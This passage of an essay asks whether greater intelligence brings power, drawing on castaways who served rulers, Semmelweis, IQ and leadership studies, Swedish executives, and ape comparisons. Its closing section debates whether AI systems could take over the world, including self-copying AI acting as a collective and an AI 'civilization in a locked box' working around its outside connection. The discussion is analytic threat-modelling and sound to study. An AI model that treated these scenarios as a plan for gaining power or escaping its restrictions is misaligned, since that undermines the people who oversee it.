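| John Jewitt, Vancouver Island, 1803 | Metalworking | Iron and tools from his ship | Maquinna | Valued slave |
| William Buckley, Australia, 1803 | Bricklaying, soldiering | Almost nothing | A family who took him for a dead relative | Accepted member of a clan |
| Charles Savage, Fiji, 1808 | Muskets | Muskets from a wreck | Naulivou of Bau | Leading fighter |
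| Samuel Patterson, Fiji, 1808 | Seamanship | Almost nothing | Villagers | Commoner |

Guerrero and Aguilar came ashore from the same shipwreck. A Maya lord sacrificed some of their companions, and disease and hard labour killed most of the rest. When Cortés sent for the survivors in 1519, only these two were left. Aguilar, who was in religious orders and had tried to keep his vows, went gladly and became an interpreter. Guerrero had married a Maya woman and had three children. He is said to have replied that his face was tattooed and his ears pierced, that the Maya treated him as a captain, and that he would stay. His willingness to join Maya society may have helped him as much as his experience as a soldier. But all the accounts of him were written by Spaniards, who could conveniently blame their defeats on a renegade, so we can't be sure how high he rose.

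Savage and Patterson also survived the same wreck. Savage took muskets to the small island of Bau and fought for its ruler, who gave him high-ranking wives. In 1813 enemies trapped him on a rocky hill during a battle, killed him and ate him. Later storytellers probably exaggerated what he did for Bau, which was already gaining power when he arrived. Patterson, who had neither weapons nor a patron, lived as a commoner for four months until a ship picked him up.

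Jewitt was the armourer of an American trading ship, the *Boston*. Its captain insulted Maquinna, a chief of the Nuu-chah-nulth people, whose men then killed 25 of the 27 people on board. Maquinna had seen Jewitt at his forge and spared him on condition that Jewitt become his slave. Jewitt saved the ship's sailmaker by claiming the man was his father. Over the next two years Jewitt made daggers, fish-hooks and a steel harpoon for whaling, and neighbouring chiefs tried to buy him.

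In Hawaii, an American captain flogged a chief, who took revenge by seizing a small schooner. Isaac Davis was its only survivor. Kamehameha got the schooner and its guns, and stopped John Young, the boatswain of another ship, from returning aboard with the news. Young and Davis handled the cannon in Kamehameha's wars to unite the islands. Young married into a chiefly family and governed the island of Hawaii for about ten years. Davis warned a rival king of a plot to poison him, and in 1810 the plotters apparently poisoned Davis instead. Kamehameha was also generous to less useful foreigners. According to the University of Adelaide's *Beachcomber narratives*, which reprints Maude's notes on 21 firsthand accounts, he gave 60 acres and 15 retainers to Archibald Campbell, a sailor who had lost both feet to frostbite.

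No one in the table did better in a powerful state than William Adams, an English pilot who reached Japan on a Dutch ship with a couple of dozen starving men. Portuguese Jesuits urged the authorities to execute them as pirates. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the warlord about to win control of the country, questioned Adams, imprisoned him for several weeks, and decided to spare him because he could be useful. Adams had apprenticed in a London shipyard, and he directed Japanese carpenters in building two European-style ships. He also taught Ieyasu some geometry. Ieyasu gave him an estate with 80 or 90 farming households but for years would not let him go home. After Ieyasu died in 1616, his son restricted the English merchants to two ports, and Adams could not persuade him to reverse the decision.

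Cabeza de Vaca, one of the four survivors of the Narváez expedition, reached an island off Texas with about 80 other men, only 15 of whom were alive by spring. Many of the islanders died of a stomach illness at the same time, and some islanders blamed the Spaniards and wanted to kill them. By his own account, one islander saved them by arguing that men with such powers would not have let so many of their own die. The islanders then refused to feed the Spaniards until they agreed to act as healers. The Spaniards blew on the sick, made the sign of the cross and prayed. Cabeza de Vaca later escaped from forced labour by becoming a trader. He carried seashells inland and brought back hides, flint and red ochre, and warring groups let him pass because they could not safely trade with one another.

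On the walk to Mexico, he and his companions became so famous for healing that crowds followed them from one community to the next, sometimes several thousand people by his account. He once cut an arrowhead out of a man's chest and stitched up the wound. People also feared him. When he lost his temper with one group and several of them fell ill and died, the others begged him to stop being angry. He had prestige and something like a shaman's power to frighten, but he used his followers only to get home.

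William Buckley, an escaped convict, lived for 32 years with the Wathaurong people near what is now Melbourne. When they met him, he was carrying a spear he had found on a grave, and they took him for the dead man come back to life. This gave him a full set of relatives, which newcomers usually lack. The Wathaurong accepted him completely, fed him, taught him to hunt and fish, and wept over him when he was in danger. Buckley came from the most industrial country in the world, but they had no use for most of what he knew. He changed almost nothing about how they lived, and he eventually forgot most of his English.

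### The people who left no account

Like the castaways who survived alone, these outsiders are a selected sample. Maquinna's men killed 25 people and spared two. Had they killed all 27, nobody would have written about life as his slave. Maude's list includes an account by William Cary, who survived when islanders killed the rest of his crew in 1825. It also includes one by Leonard Shaw, a captive in the Solomon Islands who, by his own account, was rescued when his captors were about to eat him.

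The sample is also short of people who did very well, because someone like Guerrero stayed where he was and wrote nothing, while a man who returned home could sell his story. The writers had reason to make their adventures sound more exciting. Maude suspected that James O'Connell, who lived on Ponape as a chief's son-in-law, deliberately misled readers about how he got there.

We also can't use the massacres to estimate a lone traveller's chance of being killed. The islanders often killed crews in revenge for something a captain had done, or to get the ship's guns and iron. A single person with empty hands is less of a threat and has little worth stealing, but also has no armed crew who might avenge them. Fear of that revenge probably saved many sailors.

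### An eclipse and a basin of chlorine

Christopher Columbus once used a predicted eclipse to keep his crew fed. In June 1503 he ran his last two ships aground in Jamaica because worms had eaten through the hulls, stranding himself and more than a hundred men. The local Taíno people fed them in exchange for beads and small bells. After several months the Taíno had all the beads they wanted, and Spanish mutineers had begun robbing their villages, so they brought less and less food. Columbus had an almanac that predicted a total eclipse of the moon on 29 February 1504. He called the chiefs to a meeting that day and told them that his God was angry with them and would show it with a sign in the sky. When the moon darkened, they begged him to intercede. He went to his cabin, timed the eclipse with a sandglass, and came out near the end to announce that God had forgiven them. His son Ferdinand,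 who was there, wrote that the food kept coming until a ship took them away in June.

Columbus's eclipse prediction persuaded people because it named a day, everyone could see the result, and the eclipse was over in a few hours. But it got him food, not rule over the people, and he also had armed men and an interpreter. His son's account may be embellished.

A time traveller would find the trick hard to repeat. They would have to remember the date of an eclipse, which Columbus read in a book, and find out the current date in the local calendar. A solar eclipse like the one in Twain's novel would be a poor choice, because a total one is visible from any given place only about once in 375 years, compared with every two or three years on average for a total lunar eclipse. The trick would also fail at a court with good astronomers. Chinese and Muslim astronomers could predict eclipses, and the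 Maya had tables that showed when one was possible.

The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had far better evidence than Columbus and a much more valuable message. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. In 1846 about 11% of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with less than 3% in the midwives' clinic. The doctors and students often came straight from dissecting corpses. A colleague of Semmelweis died of a similar illness after a student cut him with a knife during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of handwashing, deaths in their clinic fell to about 1.3%.

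Several leading doctors in Vienna supported Semmelweis, but most of the profession did not accept his explanation, and in 1849 he lost his post. He could not say what the doctors were carrying on their hands, because nobody yet had good evidence that germs cause disease. His theory also implied that his colleagues had killed their own patients. He made things worse by waiting until 1861 to publish a full account and by calling his opponents murderers. He died in an asylum in 1865, a few years before surgeons began to adopt antiseptic methods.

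A modern traveller could explain germs better than Semmelweis but would have much less evidence. Semmelweis's clinic delivered more than 3,000 babies a year. A village of 300 people might have 12 births a year, and if one mother in 80 died, there would be a death about every seven years. Even if handwashing prevented every death, the villagers could easily go ten years without noticing a difference. Semmelweis also spoke the language, had a medical degree and worked in the hospital he wanted to change.

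To win people's trust, a traveller would do better to start with something they could watch working, such as stitching a wound. Once people trusted the traveller's judgement, they might accept advice whose benefits they could not see.

### Useful to someone who already had power

Most of the outsiders who rose did so by helping a ruler who was competing with other rulers. Kamehameha, Ieyasu, Naulivou and the Ibedul all had enemies, and each already had an army or a country that a foreigner's skill could help to some extent. Young needed Kamehameha's warriors to protect his cannon, and Adams needed Ieyasu's carpenters. None of the ten replaced the ruler who protected him. Cabeza de Vaca had no single patron, but he depended on local people to feed him and pass him on to their neighbours.

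A stranger is easy to kill because he has no relatives, but this may also make him safe to promote. A local general with a large family might try to take the throne, whereas a foreigner has no claim to it and would lose everything if his patron fell. That would help explain why rulers gave such men land and high office, and why the men rarely had power the ruler could not take back.

Like the Spanish conquests, these cases are better evidence about the knowledge newcomers carried with them than about intelligence. Young, Davis and Savage were ordinary sailors with no reputation for genius, who happened to know how to use weapons that a ruler wanted at the time. Intelligence must have helped them learn a language and judge whom to trust, but we can't use the records to compare clever castaways with dull ones in the same position.

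A few outsiders did become rulers. In 1839 James Brooke, an Englishman, arrived in Sarawak, on Borneo. He helped its governor end a rebellion and took over the government in 1841. His family ruled until 1946. But Brooke came with a crew in his own armed ship, which he had bought with an inheritance, and British warships later fought his enemies.

Samo is better evidence that a newcomer could win a crown on merit. According to a seventh-century Frankish chronicle, he was a merchant who went to trade with the Slavs of central Europe in about 623 and joined their war against the Avars, who dominated the region. He was so useful in battle that the Slavs chose him as king, and he ruled them for 35 years. But he arrived with other merchants and came from a people the Slavs already knew. The chronicle is also the only independent source for his story.

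## Whether greater intelligence brings more power

Nobody measured the intelligence of Samo, or of any castaway who served a chief. But armies, employers and psychologists have tested millions of modern people, and researchers can look up what became of them. People who grew up in the same country at about the same time had similar knowledge available to them, so comparing them comes fairly close to holding knowledge fixed and seeing what extra intelligence adds.

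Most of these tests give an IQ score, scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores 145 or more, which is three standard deviations above the average. The tests measure fairly well how someone reasons and solves unfamiliar problems, but they include few problems that involve other people, and schooling also helps people answer the vocabulary questions.

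### Income and leadership

Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or about $200 to $620 per point. The economist Jay Zagorsky reached similar figures in 2007 from a survey that had followed thousands of Americans since their youth, but he found no clear link between IQ and wealth after allowing for other differences between people. Income is a rough measure of power over people because money buys their work. An extra $18,500 a year would just about pay one full-time worker on the American federal minimum wage.

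Grace also notes that many people who become rich and famous through mental ability, such as writers, songwriters and comedians, do it by displaying that ability. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become rich or famous. She argues that if intelligence were very useful for strategy, using it should pay at least as well as showing it off. She allows that the difference may arise only because some fields happen to give most of the rewards to a few winners. That seems likely, because a song can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, whereas an engineer can work on only one bridge at a time.

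Leadership is closer to what the traveller needs. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined the results of 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figure was 0.21 before they corrected for selection. Many studies test people whom an employer or a college has already chosen for ability, which hides part of the relation. They concluded that the link was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

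A correlation of 0.27 means that someone's expected leadership score is 0.27 times their intelligence score, if we count both in standard deviations from the average. For someone with an IQ of 145, this gives

0.27 × 3 = 0.81

Someone as intelligent as the top one in 740 people is therefore, on average, only in about the top one in five for leadership. In a band of 30 adults, we would expect about six of the others to be better leaders. Intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variation in leadership (0.27 squared), so equally intelligent people differ a great deal in how well they lead. Among 100,000 adults, about 135 would have an IQ of 145 or more. Fewer than ten of them would be among the thousand best leaders, though that is still several times the one or two we would expect if intelligence and leadership were unrelated.

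Judge and colleagues also found that leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed than with their scores on written tests. Followers may be drawn to people who seem clever, or may assume that whoever leads them must be clever. Either would disadvantage a newcomer who speaks the language only as well as a small child. The link between intelligence and leadership also depended on how much stress leaders were under and how directive they were. This fits an older theory that intelligence helps most when a leader is calm and can tell people what to do, and a stranger among foragers would seldom be in that position.

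### Too clever to follow

Extra intelligence might even become a handicap. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of why groups don't follow their cleverest member. People can follow the reasoning of someone a little cleverer than themselves but lose the thread if the gap is too wide. A leader also has to worry about members who are cleverer still and can pick holes in the plan. Simonton assumed that the comprehension gap was about one standard deviation. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the leader exceeds the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, then the leader's potential influence is

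[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of the group that is less clever than the leader but close enough to understand, and the second is the share that is cleverer. The difference is greatest when z is ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2.

| Leader's lead over the group average | Can follow the leader | Cleverer than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 50% | −16% |
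| 1 | 34% | 16% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

By this reckoning, someone three standard deviations above a village's average has hardly any rivals and hardly anyone who understands them.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. About eight colleagues, mostly subordinates, rated each manager. The researchers estimated that the managers' staff had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings to peak at a manager's IQ of about 124. Ratings actually peaked near 120 and were falling by 128.

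Antonakis and colleagues had complete data, including IQ, for only 171 of the managers. The average IQ was about 111, so probably only about 15 managers scored above 128, and the downward part of the curve depends on them. The researchers also stress that they measured opinions of a manager's behaviour, not results. The theory assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say because they worry about sounding condescending. A traveller who could explain things simply would avoid much of the penalty, though many clever people lack that skill.

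American presidents show that intelligence can affect getting power and using it differently. Simonton estimated the presidents' intelligence and found a correlation of 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, twice the figure for leaders in general. But brighter presidents tended to win election by narrower margins. There have been only a few dozen presidents, and Simonton had to rely largely on biographies, so a president's reputation may have affected both his estimated intelligence and his rating. If the pattern is real, intelligence helps someone who already holds office more than someone who, like the traveller, still has to gain it.

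### Chief executives and politicians in Sweden

Sweden has much better data, because its armed forces used to test nearly every man at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results to the later careers of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

The army's intelligence test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each man and scored his noncognitive ability, which here meant qualities such as persistence, emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The table compares the typical head of a large company (assets of more than about $1.3 billion) with other Swedish men.

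| Measure | Share of men below the typical head of a large company |
|---|---|
| Intelligence at 18 | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability at 18 | 92% |
| Height at 18 | 74% |
| Best combination of the three | 95% |
| Later income from work | 99.9% |

A man who scores above 83% of men has an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for intelligence, and on average they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers. In predicting who would run a company, Adams and colleagues gave noncognitive ability a weight of 58%, intelligence 31% and height 12%. By these weights, being 10 cm taller than a rival could make up for an IQ about nine points lower.

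Good scores helped, but were far from enough to make someone the head of a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the typical head of a large company. A preference for other careers, such as surgery or academia, doesn't fully explain this, because about 18,000 of these men had gone into management, more than 100 for every head of a large company. The heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still nearly ten times as much after allowing for the three traits. The traits therefore account for only about a tenth of the difference.

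Heirs who ran their family's company scored about half a standard deviation lower for intelligence than the heads of companies without a controlling family, as might be expected when the position comes by birth. Founders who still ran their family companies scored barely higher than the heirs. Founders are the closest cases in these records to the lone traveller, because they built an organisation instead of being promoted within one. However, most of the companies were small, and the founders had Swedish banks, courts and roads to help them.

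Politicians show a similar pattern. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues studied more than 200,000 people who stood for election in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won. They measured the men's ability by the army's scores for intelligence and leadership potential. Ability rose at each step, from candidates who lost, to local councillors, to mayors, to members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were about as able as people in elite professions.

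Politicians were abler than their own brothers and sisters, who had the same parents and much the same upbringing, so family background does not explain their higher ability. The politicians' parents also closely matched the whole population in income and social class. A clever person from a poor Swedish family could therefore rise, which is some of the best evidence that ability can bring power without rank or inherited money. But Dal Bó and colleagues point out that practically every route to office ran through an existing party. The parties drew up the ranked lists that voters chose between, and they seem to have promoted their more able members. Of the members of parliament elected in 2010, 72% had already served on a local council.

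### Authority and trust

Everyone in these studies lived among institutions. The executives took over firms that already had staff and bank accounts, and the mayors took over budgets that their predecessors had set up. None of the studies includes a clever person with no employer, party, legal rights or common language. Their correlations might overstate how much intelligence would help the traveller, because modern institutions look for talent and promote it. They might also understate it, because modern tools let people of average ability do things that once took a clever person. Grace observes that geniuses today live much like everybody else.

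In May 2026 a writer on AI argued that most power comes from institutions, and that people get it by having enough authority and trust to make large numbers of others work with them. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, whatever goes on in the president's head. The writer argued that we misjudge this because we think of games such as Go and Diplomacy, whose designers have removed nearly everything except strategic reasoning. The writer suspected that extreme power might be even less closely related to skill at abstract reasoning than to height.

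The Swedish figures contradict the remark about height, at least for chief executives, because intelligence counted more than twice as much as height. But they support the main argument, since noncognitive ability counted nearly twice as much as intelligence, and the three traits together left most of the executives' pay unexplained.

The same writer argued that intelligence does more for groups than for the individuals who have it. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor in 1833 and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built a global empire. The economist Garett Jones uses statistics to make a similar argument. He argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity, because people in cleverer societies save more, cooperate more and can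 build things that no individual could.

Trevithick is a good example of an inventor who did not profit from his invention, though other inventors of his time became rich. The national comparison is much weaker evidence. Many estimates of national IQ come from small or unrepresentative samples. Rich countries can also afford the schooling, food and medicine that raise test scores, so prosperity may cause much of the difference in scores. If Jones is right, however, a single clever person like the traveller would add a little to the village's prosperity and get only a small share of the gain.

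### Why the most powerful are rarely the cleverest

Several people replied to the May 2026 argument by saying that other traits can matter without making intelligence unimportant. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they could not, which suggests that some minimum intelligence is necessary even if it is not enough. Adams and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their three traits.

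Even if intelligence were the most important single cause of power, we should expect the powerful to be less clever than the best physicists. So the fact that physicists don't run the world also doesn't show that intelligence matters little for power. Suppose we pick the most powerful person in a population of a million, who is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. If the correlation between intelligence and power is 0.27, that person's expected IQ is about 119, and 100,000 people are cleverer. If the correlation is 0.6, which would be very high for social science, the expected IQ is about 143, and more than 2,000 people are still cleverer.

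This reply defends intelligence as one cause of power among several, but it does little to show that the traveller would gain power, because a person who is exceptional in only one of the necessary traits will usually lose to someone who is fairly good at all of them. One participant in the debate thought that ten more IQ points would have made a certain successful politician worse at winning power, because voters like instinct and see a pause for thought as weakness. That is a guess about one man, though it agrees with what Antonakis and colleagues found about managers.

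### Whether human differences are too small

A more serious problem with all these data is that people differ far less from one another in intelligence than they do from lions. If the whole human range is narrow, we can't learn from studies of executives what a much larger advantage in intelligence would do.

Grace rejects this objection, using chess as her example. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. By the usual formula, the weaker player would score about one point in 100,000 games. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is large even compared with the range below it. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Grace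 argues that if people differ this much, a strong link between intelligence and power should be visible among them.

As with Carlsen's wins, though, much of the gap in chess skill comes from knowledge players bring to the game, and people might differ less in other skills. Chess still refutes the general claim that people are too alike for their differences to matter.

A 1999 chess match shows how far one person's skill can go against numbers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how the world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team that more than 50,000 people joined at some point. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he won after four months and 62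 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the result less impressive. The rules of chess also gave Kasparov the same pieces as the team at the start, despite its numbers.

The value of a large advantage in intelligence also depends on the task. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because any careful adult can already play it perfectly. Fork design has very little, because a handle with prongs provides most of the benefit. The weather is too chaotic for even a vastly better forecaster to predict much further ahead. Contests between people usually have more headroom, because the winner only has to be better than the opponent, however good both become. A very intelligent person might therefore gain more from outwitting a rival general than from improving a spade, though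 this advantage might not last if the rival found advisers.

Grace also points out that species of every level of intelligence live side by side, and that elephants do not rule gnats. This is better evidence that more intelligent species don't always take control than that they can't. Elephants have no use for gnats, and they have far less power over nature than humans, who have driven many large species to extinction.

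### Children and apes

We can see the effect of a larger gap by comparing people with other apes. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her co-authors gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were about social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a gaze or understanding a pointing finger.

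| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social world | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at physical problems, but got about twice as many of the social ones right. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that a special talent for learning from others sets young humans apart. The result strongly supports the cultural niche hypothesis, because if two-year-olds were much better than chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, it should have shown up in the physical tests.

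The test has two weaknesses. Most of the apes were several years older than the children, and many were adults, so it compares human minds early in their development with ape minds much further along. Adult humans can solve physical problems that no chimpanzee can. Comparing adults with adults might be fairer, but adult humans have learned so much from other people that the test could no longer separate ability from culture. The testers were also human, which may have made the social tests easier for the children.

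Psychologists have also tried the reverse, giving an ape access to human culture. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home almost as if she were their child. After years of training, she could say about four words. Chimpanzees' throats and tongues are badly suited to speech, and other chimpanzees later learned many signs, but none has gained anything like a human education. So teachers and knowledge are not enough either without a mind that can use them.

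### Dividing the credit

Yudkowsky tried to work out how much of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from pooling what people learn, because the answer bears on how much a machine might gain by becoming smarter than us. If most of our lead came from the ability to accumulate knowledge, and a species gains that ability only once, then a better brain might not bring another lead of the same size.

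He first notes that there are far more humans than chimpanzees, and that humans communicate much better. He argues that any part of humans' advantage that we credit to writing and large populations can't also be credited to bigger brains. Similarly, if an investment portfolio grows by 20%, the more of the gain we credit to its shares, the less we can credit to its bonds.

The obvious answer is that the two causes depend on each other. If chimpanzees could pass skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But this does not settle how much a further increase in intelligence would add once a species has both. Yudkowsky carries the argument on through several rounds of reply:

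1. Perhaps people crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and nobody can gain by crossing it again.
2. Perhaps people are only just over it. They have to teach each skill slowly to one learner after another. Beings who could copy a skill completely, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins", would accumulate far more.
3. Perhaps the first small step over the threshold brings most of the benefit.
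4. If so, the printing press should not have made as much difference as it seems to have done, because people could already speak and write.

Simple arithmetic illustrates the third reply. Suppose a society's progress score is the number of people multiplied by the share of their discoveries that others keep. A thousand people who keep 1% score 10, while 100 million who keep nothing score zero. If the thousand keep everything, they score 1,000, but 100 million who keep 1% score a million. So going from nothing to 1% can matter more than going from 1% to 100%, unless the population is also large.

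Yudkowsky doesn't give a percentage for either cause. He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but thinks it very unlikely that we have crossed them all. That is reasonable, since nothing suggests that human minds are the best possible. But his argument is about what might lie beyond human ability, and it gives no reason to think that one person with the usual human limitations could do without everyone else's knowledge.

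The size of the human brain is some evidence that greater intelligence brings more power. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about a fifth of the body's energy. If our ancestors had already been clever enough for every practical purpose, their brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, because smaller brains need less food. Their brains grew, so extra intelligence must have remained useful enough to justify the food it required. Henrich's theory explains the same growth differently. A larger brain is worth feeding only if there is plenty to learn, so as shared knowledge accumulated, it favoured better learners, who then added to it. If he is right, the value of the extra intelligence depended on having other people to learn from, and the growth of the brain is not evidence that a very intelligent person would do well alone.

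Success in natural selection also means having surviving children, which is different from having power. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of the highest human intelligence, had only one child. His brain was evidently not twice the normal size, so its volume was mostly not what made him exceptional.

Yudkowsky concedes it is plausible that even a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's, might take a while to build advanced tools if it were "dropped into the thirteenth century" knowing no physics or chemistry. He adds that we can't be sure, because we can't list all the options such a mind might find. The human traveller knows some physics and chemistry but has an ordinary mind. If missing facts and tools might delay a superintelligence, they would certainly delay a person with an IQ of 145.

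He also suggests a way to tell whether thinking or equipment is holding a field back. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which implies that a lack of ideas limits the work more than a lack of machines. Astronomers book every minute on a large telescope, so thinking faster would mostly mean waiting longer for telescope time. A traveller who had to smelt iron before making a tool would be more like the astronomers, limited more by equipment than by thinking.

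### How far this applies to AI

Yudkowsky and Grace agree that a lone human is a poor model for an AI system in some respects. Such a system can read much of what people have written, so it starts with more knowledge than a Stone Age genius had. Grace's best guess in 2022 was that AI systems would be better than people at extracting information from the written record and at coordinating with one another. She thought they might miss unwritten knowledge, such as habits or the know-how built into a factory, unless people gave them the same access that people get.

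An AI system can also copy itself, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, whereas a human team can't transfer its best player's skill to the other members. That is one reason Kasparov's thousands of opponents lost. Yudkowsky therefore suggests imagining "an entire human civilization in a locked box", planning how to get the most from its slow connection to the outside, rather than a solitary spirit. Critics of the May 2026 argument similarly said that a single AI is already a collective because it can duplicate itself and share what it learns. One said that it would not need to win allies, because it could delegate every task to another copy.

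Even so, Grace doubts that a somewhat superhuman system would gain power quickly. In her view, someone twice as clever as anybody else earns only a larger share of what everyone's work has produced, not the use of technology that is twice as good. A machine may not get even that share, since its owners would normally keep the money. It might have no right to own property, vote or make contracts, and people might hesitate to rely on it because they can't tell what its goals are. AI systems have become far more capable since she wrote, so her argument now has to depend more on these restrictions than on any weakness in the systems. She also thought the total amount of machine thinking mattered, and that AI systems could probably take over the world if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann.

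In 2026, people disagreed about how firm the restrictions are. The writer who attributed power to authority and trust expected companies run largely by AI to outcompete others in the ordinary way, and thought this more likely than one machine outthinking everybody. One critic replied that AI may have an advantage in winning trust too, because it could talk to every voter individually. Someone else answered that reaching people is easier than proving who has authorised an action, and that few companies were working on the second problem. Another critic said AI differs from a brilliant but powerless human because governments and large firms are already using it. On this view, AI systems get their access as William Adams and John Young did, from people who already have power and want more.
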